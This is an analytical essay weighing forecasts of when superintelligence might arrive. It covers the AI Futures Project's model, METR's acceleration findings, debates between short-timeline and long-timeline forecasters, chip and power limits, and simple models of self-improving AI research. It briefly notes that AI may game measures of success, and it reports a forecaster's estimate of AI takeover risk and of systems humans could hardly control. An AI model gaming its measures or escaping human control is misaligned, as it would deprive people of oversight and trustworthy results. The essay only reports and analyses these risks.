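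The uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon but harder to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 implies an automated coder around September 2027, and 1.2 implies one around May 2029.

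All three methods produced similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But it admits its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed what they already believed.

### From coding to superintelligence

An automated coder would build experiments quickly, but someone would still have to decide which ones to run. The model's term for this skill is research taste, which covers setting a direction, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Because computing power for experiments is limited, after a certain point a company gains little from faster coding and much more from better choices. Lifland estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher does.

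The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human's. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, and how fast that taste improves.

The evidence on taste is mixed. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. Models seem weaker at open-ended work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring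 philosophical arguments. METR (2026) is uncertain but thinks it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models available, can fully automate AI research.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The speed of this stage depends mainly on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. As AI gets better at choosing experiments, each one becomes more valuable, but good ideas get harder to find, and either effect could be stronger.

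If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the typical ratio in the calculations behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take about 19 months. With a ratio of 1.2, they take 13 years. The new model's middle estimate in December 2025 was 1.2, counting only improvements in taste, though doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Growth in computing power makes takeoff faster than in these calculations, and Lifland also allowed for AI speeding up chip design and production. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three.

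The model's weakest part is its forecast of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a stage on the way to superintelligence. The model tracks skill at AI research, and the group describes its conversion of that skill into general ability as very rough. A system could be brilliant at designing training runs and still be mediocre at other tasks, such as negotiating a contract.

Kokotajlo answers part of this worry. He takes seriously that current AI doesn't learn well on the job and needs far more data than a person does. But he is not sure AI has to overcome either limit before AI research can speed up dramatically. If it doesn't, automated researchers could find the missing methods themselves, and other fields would follow. That is plausible, though it assumes that more research can find those methods quickly.

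### How the dates moved

The forecasters first moved their dates later, then earlier. In December 2025, their new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had.

With Lifland's settings, the older model forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, for January 2027. The new model forecast it for December 2031. About two years of this roughly five-year delay came from correcting the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The older model had overestimated this speedup, partly because of a bug, and had ignored that discoveries get harder to make. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the limited supply of computing power for experiments, and new estimates for time horizons each added about a year. The group says these corrections changed its views more than any new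 evidence about AI did.

The forecasters made the later revisions in response to events. In April 2026 they shortened their estimates of the METR trend's doubling time, and coding agents were also selling quickly. These are their median dates for an automated coder.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
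| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians don't show how much the forecasters differ in their uncertainty. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Progress also remained slower than the original AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace and later at about 75%.

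In November the forecast dates moved earlier again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

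That surprise was the main reason all of the forecasters came to predict a SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They supported the new dates with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their model.

| What the method extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
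| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed gained per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which software improves itself ever faster | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Rows with two months depend on a further assumption. The index calculation gives December if staff reports of past speed-ups are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. The date in the last row is later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues think most of the simple methods may be too cautious because these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation.

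The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either would shift several dates together. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warn of possible errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

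Mowshowitz thinks the change was in the right direction but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also wonders why people needed METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

### Two other forecasters who moved

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November, he forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that it would arrive by 2030 at the latest, and plausibly in 2027. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to TED-AI than to the stricter definition of ASI.

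Some of his reasons concern how AI companies now work. Over the summer of 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. These figures show that researchers rely on AI much more than they did, but higher spending does not necessarily mean proportionally faster progress.

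Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is often just a means to it, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain why.

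He adds that much AI research is persistent searching and combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the value of its central mechanism.

The analogy is good for work such as making a given training run cheaper, where a researcher can tell from a number whether an idea worked. It is weaker for ideas about training that can only be tested in large, expensive runs, because a computer can check a proof without running an experiment. Models also still do badly on the tasks that METR's staff scored by judgment. Patel grants some of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he says that models' poor ability to learn limits how productive they are, and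 that it is naive to expect today's systems to automate all white-collar work.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI. The same month, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe" one in three if development does not slow. He described systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. This standard is closer to ASI than Patel's.

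Christiano's reasoning follows the same steps as the AI Futures Model. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the short-term worry is that AI development is "increasingly automated", which rapidly raises both the amount and the quality of research labour. He estimates that superintelligence probably won't arrive by November 2027.

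Kokotajlo goes further and expects it in 2027. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in that debate, the AI researcher Ege Erdil, gives the same outcome about a 20% chance, though his median date for full automation is 2040.

### What company leaders say, and what they stand to gain

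By early 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that AGI would arrive within five years. They mean different things by AGI, and most of their dates are for something short of superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, a definition close to that of TED-AI. Anthropic predicts that such a system will exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all but describes this one as unlikely to come true.

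In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and 3,000 days from then would be late 2032. OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which sounds more like a SAR than superintelligence.

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Since about 2001, his co-founder Shane Legg has given human-level AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", the least demanding of these milestones, would arrive before 2028.

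All four have a commercial interest in being believed. Investors will pay more for a company that seems about to automate most intellectual work, and Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public. The same interest affects outside forecasters, because they use the companies' surveys and usage figures. Anthropic also decided which of its confidential evidence METR could publish.

But predicting early dates can hurt these companies too. An executive who says superintelligence is near and might be dangerous gives governments a reason to regulate the product. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but speaking as a private citizen, he said he wants AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms "right now", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Stopping that work seems unlikely to help OpenAI's sales.

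Company leaders also see unreleased models and internal results before anyone else. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while most other groups had expected too little. Their dates therefore deserve some weight, even though they profit from them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give such claims a little weight. They reason, sensibly, that if nobody at the AI companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour.

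## The case for ten to fifty years

Ten to fifty years from late 2026 is 2036 to 2076. The 2023 survey's date for machines that can do every task and the LEAP panel's median for AGI both fall in that range. Some people who follow AI closely and agree that it is improving fast also expect a wait of this length. They think some part of the route to superintelligence will take much longer than the AI Futures Project expects, but they differ on which part. Ege Erdil doubts that better software is enough without many more chips and much more data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the world will adopt AI slowly and that superintelligence is a confused idea. Yann LeCun thinks researchers have yet to invent the right kind of system.

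### Inputs that have to grow together

Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind who previously helped run Epoch AI. In the November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, he traced most of their disagreement to the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. For this to happen, the loop of AI improving AI would have to continue through many factors of ten before it stopped, and fit something like ten years of progress into six months.

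Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of superhuman experts within three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both told Patel that the gap was not huge, and they are right, since someone who sees a one-in-five chance of this before 2029 is still concerned about it.

If the loop fizzles out, progress has to wait for more chips, power stations and data from the rest of the economy, which take years to build or collect. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Superintelligence could come earlier, because full automation includes physical work, or later, because an AI could do every job adequately without being much better than the best humans. His dates seem to have moved a good deal, since the first section of Patel's 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

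Economists have formalized the idea that one scarce input can hold back everything else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, trace it to work by Michael Kremer and Charles Jones on "weak links". If a product needs several kinds of work and one kind can't easily replace another, the slowest kind limits the total. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. Demirer and his co-authors estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software, which is low enough that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

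The size of the effect is surprising. Suppose output depends equally on machine work M and human work H, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

output = (½ × M⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling M raises output by 21%. Multiplying M by ten raises output by 26%, and so does multiplying it by a million. If machine work counted for 90% of the formula instead of half, even an unlimited amount would raise output to only slightly more than double. The equal weights are invented, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights, as long as the elasticity is below 1.

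The ceiling disappears if AI can do the human part too, so the weak-link argument is compatible with superintelligence arriving soon. It shows that AI could be superb at most tasks for years while the economy changed only moderately. The date of full automation depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and nobody has a list of those. A LEAP panelist quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* guessed that there may be thousands or even millions of bottlenecks, most of which will become visible only when everything around them speeds up.

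### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, something like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but over decades and under human control. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They don't claim that progress will stop at the advanced AI they describe, but they think trying to see past it would be futile.

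Their main argument is about what happens after an invention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) divided the process into better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software. He uses the slow electrification of factories to show why. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, with poor results. The large gains came once they realised that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them arrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

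Narayanan also thinks unreliability holds back adoption more than lack of ability does. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at 70% of its tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any given task. A business can use the first kind of agent on the tasks it always gets right, but the second is close to useless without supervision. Benchmarks give both the same score. Narayanan's team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

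Even if all this is true, superintelligence could still arrive in 2030, since a system can exist long before it changes the economy. Slow adoption would delay the system itself only if AI has to be used in the world in order to improve, and Narayanan has argued that it often does. Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, describes his reasoning in their joint piece, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to put it into real use to find out how it fails. They must wait for that data, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. This argument is good for cars but weaker for AI research, where the users are the developers' own colleagues and a failed experiment hurts nobody.

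Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of superintelligence, which they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In the keynote, Narayanan separates four ideas that people often conflate: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of these implies any of the others. The hard part of developing a cure for cancer, which superintelligence is supposed to deliver, is the clinical trials. These can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however much computing is done in a laboratory. There is also a limit to how well some tasks can be done. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and Narayanan thinks that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits and that people are already close to them.

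The point about ceilings is a fair criticism of the usual definitions, because nothing can be much better than the best humans at virtually everything if people are already close to the best possible performance at many tasks. But an AI that only equalled people at those tasks and far surpassed them at hacking, persuasion and chip design would still deserve most of the attention that superintelligence gets. Long clinical trials would delay the benefits of such a system but wouldn't prevent it from existing.

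Narayanan's other argument is more original. He says that in most tasks our learning and tools limit us far more than our biology does. A visitor from the ancient past would find us superintelligent, though our brains are the same. AI is one more tool, he argues, so better AI makes people more capable too, and the comparison that matters is between people with AI and AI acting alone. The two may not stay close, though. A person with a chess program plays far better than a person without one, but mainly because the program chooses the moves.

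Narayanan says the framework behind his forecast is right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improving AI as an example. When Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of its research AI was doing, he replied that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, which is not the same as faster progress. He expects people to remain essential for the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify. He also thinks they should remain essential, and that AI research with no people in the loop is a better target for regulation than superintelligence is. Because his forecast of a slow transition is partly a recommendation, he has less reason to expect slow change if companies ignore it.

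### The view that current methods will not get there

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. In his view, predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves. He wants systems that learn a model of the world, largely from video, and use it to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company built on that idea.

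In Narayanan's summary, François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, thinks humans build their ideas out of a few "atoms of meaning" that they can combine in endless ways. Our poor memory may even help, because it forces us to find efficient ways to represent a problem. Language models can store and retrieve enormous numbers of patterns, so they face less pressure to do so.

Narayanan adds that people improve their understanding of a problem while they work on it. Someone can sleep on a problem and come back the next day much better at it, which today's AI can't do. He expected researchers working on "continual learning", meaning AI that keeps learning after its training ends, to be trying to fix this, but found them mostly trying to stop models from forgetting old skills when they learn new ones. He says these are all hypotheses that need testing.

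Patel and Kokotajlo both grant that today's models learn poorly, but they don't think this implies a long wait, because automated researchers might find the missing method. Getting a date from the new-methods view also requires a guess about how hard the invention will be. The wait could easily be 30 years if it takes an insight that nobody is close to, but a company with good AI researchers might finish within a year if it takes a few thousand well-chosen experiments.

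### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will improve as quickly at tasks where a computer can't check the answer. AI has improved fastest where a computer can, as with a proof or a program that has to pass tests. Developers can let a model attempt these problems thousands of times and reward the attempts that work. They can't check a sales pitch or a decision about which drug to develop in this way. Patel says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He also says AI is currently worse than people at almost everything.

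The results of 2026 leave little doubt about AI's progress in mathematics. Besides the prize problem, Patel points to hundreds of results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had pursued for decades. But mathematics is more than proof, as Toby Ord objected, and Patel concedes that there has been more progress on work that can be clearly checked, such as finding counterexamples, than on new theories.

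ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what the new-methods camp cares about. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the leading models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. By November, as Mowshowitz reported, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. That is a large rise in eight months on a test designed to expose a weakness in current methods. It doesn't settle whether new methods are needed, because the games are small and have clear winning conditions, and an adapted setup contains some human help. But it is a reason to be less confident that models cannot learn new rules as they go.

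Patel has two reasons to expect skills learned on one task to carry over to others. The first is that this has happened before. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models became useful in many other fields. GPT-6 is still narrow by human standards, but it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything.

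The other reason is his claim that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where answers can be checked. The machine learning researcher Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to define what to measure, and that most of the work is turning fuzzy goals into measures AI can't game. Patel answers that general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly an AI masters a new video game. A more fanciful one is whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. If AI researchers can improve scores like these automatically, he argues, the resulting systems will be better at everything else too.

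Wu's objection also raises the problem of data, since an AI needs examples of good negotiation or good management to learn from. Patel's more concrete answer here is a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, comparing public collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. However, the study covered pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. A shortage of expert judgment would matter more in later training, when a model learns to do a job well.

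In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) explains why the recent news from Anthropic doesn't help with this question. METR found that AI was speeding up AI research. People with long timelines mostly dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to AI that beats top experts in every field, which they think needs data from outside AI research. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. He is right that METR didn't study the step beyond AI research, so someone who thought in October that skills would not spread has no reason to change their mind.

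Gains on work that can be checked automatically may carry over only partly to other work, and the date depends heavily on how much. In an earlier example, the length of tasks that AI can complete had to grow 50-fold, which would take 20 months at the recent pace. If each doubling took four times as long on work that nobody can check automatically, the same increase would take nearly seven years. With partial transfer, superintelligence could therefore arrive in the 2030s, later than Kokotajlo expects but near the early end of this section's range.

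### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for a gap between what AI can do and its practical effect, because AI coding tools are good and millions of people use them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. These are the results for developers who had adopted all three.

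| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So 180% more coding activity, measured in commits, came with only 30% more released software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users have trouble finding the good ones, and we can't tell which from the data.

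Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, use these results to support their "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, build it, and then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has shrunk the building work, but they expect engineers to keep doing the rest. They also looked for job losses. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers, though that figure depends on companies answering honestly. Economists at the Federal Reserve, however, found that jobs for software engineers were growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have without AI.

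Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that better AI won't remove the outer layers, which seems too strong. Working out what customers need is a cognitive task, and an AI that did it better than the best product managers would be an obvious candidate for the job. Accountability is different, because a law can require a named person to answer for a product however good the AI is. As they say, people can choose to keep humans accountable even if the technical barriers fall.

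The GitHub results have limits too, since they exclude most software that companies write for their own use and measure quality only indirectly. Counting releases can also miss increases in output, because a team that publishes an update every month may keep that schedule while putting twice as much into each one. Above all, the study measures people using AI, so it provides good evidence about the bottleneck today but much less about how long it will last. Demirer and colleagues say this depends partly on whether future tools write code that needs less review.

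AI is further behind at physical work. Erdil told Patel he expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Someone with that forecast would not expect robots to rewire old houses soon after. This matters indirectly for superintelligence, because a system that is brilliant at design would still need people, or much better robots, to build its chip factories and run its laboratories.

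### Chips, power and money

Until AI can improve itself without more hardware, its progress depends on a growing supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it was growing roughly sixfold a year. Both rates are very fast, but at the slower one, the same proportional increase takes about twice as long.

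| Growth in computing power per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| Sixfold (2023) | 1.3 years |
| 2.5-fold (2024 to mid-2026) | 2.5 years |
| 1.4-fold (hypothetical) | 6.8 years |
| 1.2-fold (hypothetical) | 12.6 years |

Suppose superintelligence needed a thousand times today's computing power and no new ideas. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, superintelligence would arrive in about seven and a half years, in 2034. At 1.4-fold growth, it would take until about 2047. If growth stayed at 2.5-fold for five years and then dropped to 1.4-fold, the date would be in the late 2030s. Nobody knows the real requirement, but the same assumption about it can lead to very different dates depending on how fast computing power grows.

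Growth can't continue at this pace for long. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, could supply 946 megawatts to its computers. A site a hundred times as powerful, built with the same chips, would use about a fifth of all the electricity the United States consumes. More efficient chips will reduce that share, but they would have to improve enormously to offset the whole increase. Money is also a limit, because spending on chips can't grow faster than the AI companies' revenue forever, and that revenue can't keep growing fourfold a year for long.

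Better methods get more out of each chip, but Ramez Naam doubts that they will be enough to keep progress from slowing. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

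These limits explain how someone can think superintelligence has a fair chance of arriving before 2029 and still have a median estimate of 2040. The inputs are growing unusually fast now, so the next few years are unusually likely to produce a breakthrough. If they don't, growth in the inputs slows, and the remaining probability spreads over decades. Even a late arrival by this reckoning would be fairly soon. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, calls himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not one happens.

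### What would change their minds

Erdil's forecast depends most on whether better software can speed up AI progress without many more chips. The best evidence that it can would be a company whose progress kept accelerating for a year or two while its stock of chips barely grew. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is weaker evidence because, as Tadepalli points out, METR did not rule out that extra computing power for experiments explained an important part of the speedup. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are another test. If robots are still slow at laundry at the end of that year, and AI still fails at many video games, even 2040 might look early for full automation.

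Narayanan says that AI could do 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs without causing a sudden break, so more automation at the AI companies would do little to change his mind. It would count against his view if software releases and use grew as fast as the amount of code, or if any industry reorganised itself around AI in three years instead of thirty. He is also running an experiment that could produce evidence against his view. His team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have already solved but not yet made public, and the people who solved it judge the result. In September Narayanan said that the agents had shown limits in creativity and judgment, and that developers might overcome these in the near future. He would consider it a real break if AI built its own successors with no people in the process.

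An ordinary language model that learned a job the way a new employee does would give people who think current methods are a dead end the clearest evidence that they are wrong. It might start as a poor video editor and become a good one after six months with the same client, without anyone retraining it. High scores on new tests are less persuasive, because developers can prepare for a test once they know what it looks like.

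The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, so events may soon test whether skill at AI research transfers to other work. If a SAR arrives on time and AI that beats top experts at everything follows within a year or so, most of the arguments for a long wait will have failed. If a SAR arrives but still can't run a sales team or a hospital ward by 2032, the people who doubted that its skills would transfer will have been right.

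## Whether AI research will speed itself up

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about whether better software can keep producing still better software without many more chips. In a simple growth model, this process can either continue or slow down, depending on how much progress research effort produces and how far good thinking can replace experiments, and nobody has measured either of these well.

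### The loop in symbols

Let S be the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. If S doubles, the same chips do twice as much. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. Suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r measures how much quality improves as total research effort grows. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles the quality. If r is less than 1, quality less than doubles, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

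When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips do more research, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S.

To double S, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the researchers are now twice as productive, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

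2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 4.9 and the third takes 4.0. The total never exceeds about 33 months, however many doublings you include. Software can't become infinitely good in under three years, as this calculation implies, so progress must reach some limit, and a lot depends on how far away that limit is. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down.

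| r | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 6 months | 4.9 months | 2.7 months | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When r is 0.7, progress slows, but the software still improves 32-fold in the first five years. Someone who expects the loop to lose momentum can therefore still expect an eventful few years first.

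### Estimates of r

If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. Staff and computing power for experiments have also been roughly tripling each year, so they set r at 1, exactly on the borderline. The result is exactly 1 largely because the growth figures are rounded. They also list several other estimates of software progress, which give very different values of r.

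| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | r, if research effort triples each year | Each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 0.70 times as long |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| 3-fold (pre-training) | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.4 | 3.3 |

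The growth of research effort is uncertain too. If effort had only doubled each year, every value of r in the table would be about 60% higher. The AI Futures Project has used values from both ends of the plausible range. The ratio of 0.7 in the calculations behind *AI 2027* corresponds to an r of about 2, and the middle estimate of 1.2 in its December 2025 model corresponds to about 0.8.

Erdil doesn't rule out high returns to research (a high r). He co-wrote a 2024 survey of estimates of r, which found it possible that returns are high enough for AI research to keep speeding itself up, though the evidence was mixed.

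All this assumes that AI does the entire job of research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each extra point on the index has historically required about 15% more software efficiency. If r is 1, the loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

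Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which is probably too high, but even that is only 9% per point, below the threshold.

This puts the loop at a bit more than half the strength it needs, whereas Ramez Naam thought it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was improving quickly. If AI gave no real help over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent figure would be 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the benefit per point is probably rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

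### Ideas need testing

AI research needs both labour and computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on chips. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research multiplies only the labour.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a rough formula for combining them, which Kwa (2026), writing for METR, quotes:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

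With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the researchers' speed then makes research only 1.46 times as fast. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 1.12 times as long, so the loop that ran away in 33 months now slows down. It would keep accelerating only if r were above 1.8.

Acceleration is harder to sustain if labour is a poor substitute for computing power, because adding labour can then raise the pace of research only up to a ceiling. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the pace, because they would all be waiting for the same chips. At that ceiling, with an r of 1.4, each doubling of software quality would take 1.64 times as long as the last.

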